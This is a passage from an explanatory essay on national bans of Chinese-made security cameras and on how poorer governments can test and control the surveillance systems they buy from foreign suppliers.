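China's government accused Australia's defence minister of "over-stretching the concept of national security", according to The Daily Aus' *The Aus Govt has ordered the removal of China made security cameras*. Hikvision asked Canada to act on "facts rather than prejudice", according to CyberInsider's *Canada orders Hikvision to shut down operations over national security concerns*. Both have some grounds for complaint, because no government has published proof that Hikvision or Dahua took footage from its buildings. Canada has kept the contents of its order confidential, so the public can't weigh the evidence, though the Federal Court judged that evidence strong enough to keep the order in force.

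India's measures look the most like industrial policy. The government encourages domestic production while excluding Chinese chips, and Krishnan's title pairs the two. The local companies that gained had been asking for customers as well as security. But a policy can serve both industry and security, and the tests also inconvenienced Bosch, Hanwha and Motorola, so they were not simply a favour to Indian firms at China's expense.

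The main argument against requiring proof is that buyers usually can't get it. Encryption hides what leaves the network, and Paterson said the government would have no way of knowing whether Australia's cameras sent information to China (DW). A ministry does little harm by replacing cheap cameras in its own offices on suspicion alone, but closing down a company's business in a whole country needs better evidence because it also affects shopkeepers who have nothing to hide from Beijing.

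A fairer rule would set the same requirements for every foreign supplier. *Is Australia's fear over Chinese-made surveillance cameras justified?*, an opinion article in the South China Morning Post, argues for general rules on all technology that collects critical data. Britain's order applies only to companies under one Chinese law, although American companies also have to obey demands from their government. A government may reasonably trust an ally more than a rival, but it should then say that it is judging the supplier's home country rather than the camera. Countries close to neither Washington nor Beijing have more use for the general rule.

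### What can a poorer state afford?

Many buyers of safe city systems can't do what Britain and India did. India could dictate terms because many companies wanted to sell there, and Huawei paid for an inspection centre in Banbury because British telephone companies were valuable customers. Zambia and Guinea have less to offer, and a tied loan may leave a government with only one supplier to negotiate with.

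Some of the remedies cost little compared with the systems. One per cent of the $210 million cost of Zambia's system would pay ten engineers $40,000 a year for five years, if the country could find and keep them. That team could hold the administrator accounts, keep an independent log and run the yearly shutdown test.

Poorer states can also share the cost of testing. Cameras of the same model with the same firmware behave the same in Lusaka as in Vilnius, so the published Lithuanian results are useful to anyone running the versions tested. Several governments could pay one laboratory to test each new release before any of them installed it. Suppliers might refuse to share their source code, but the group could buy the cameras in a shop and monitor what they send without the suppliers' permission.

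A government that has signed a bad contract can still take back some control. It can change every password the installers set, close the maintenance connection when nobody is using it, and keep copies of its own watchlist photographs. The supplier may object that this breaches the warranty. If the government cannot do these things without losing technical support, its contract gives the supplier a veto, and it can remove that veto when the contract comes up for renewal.
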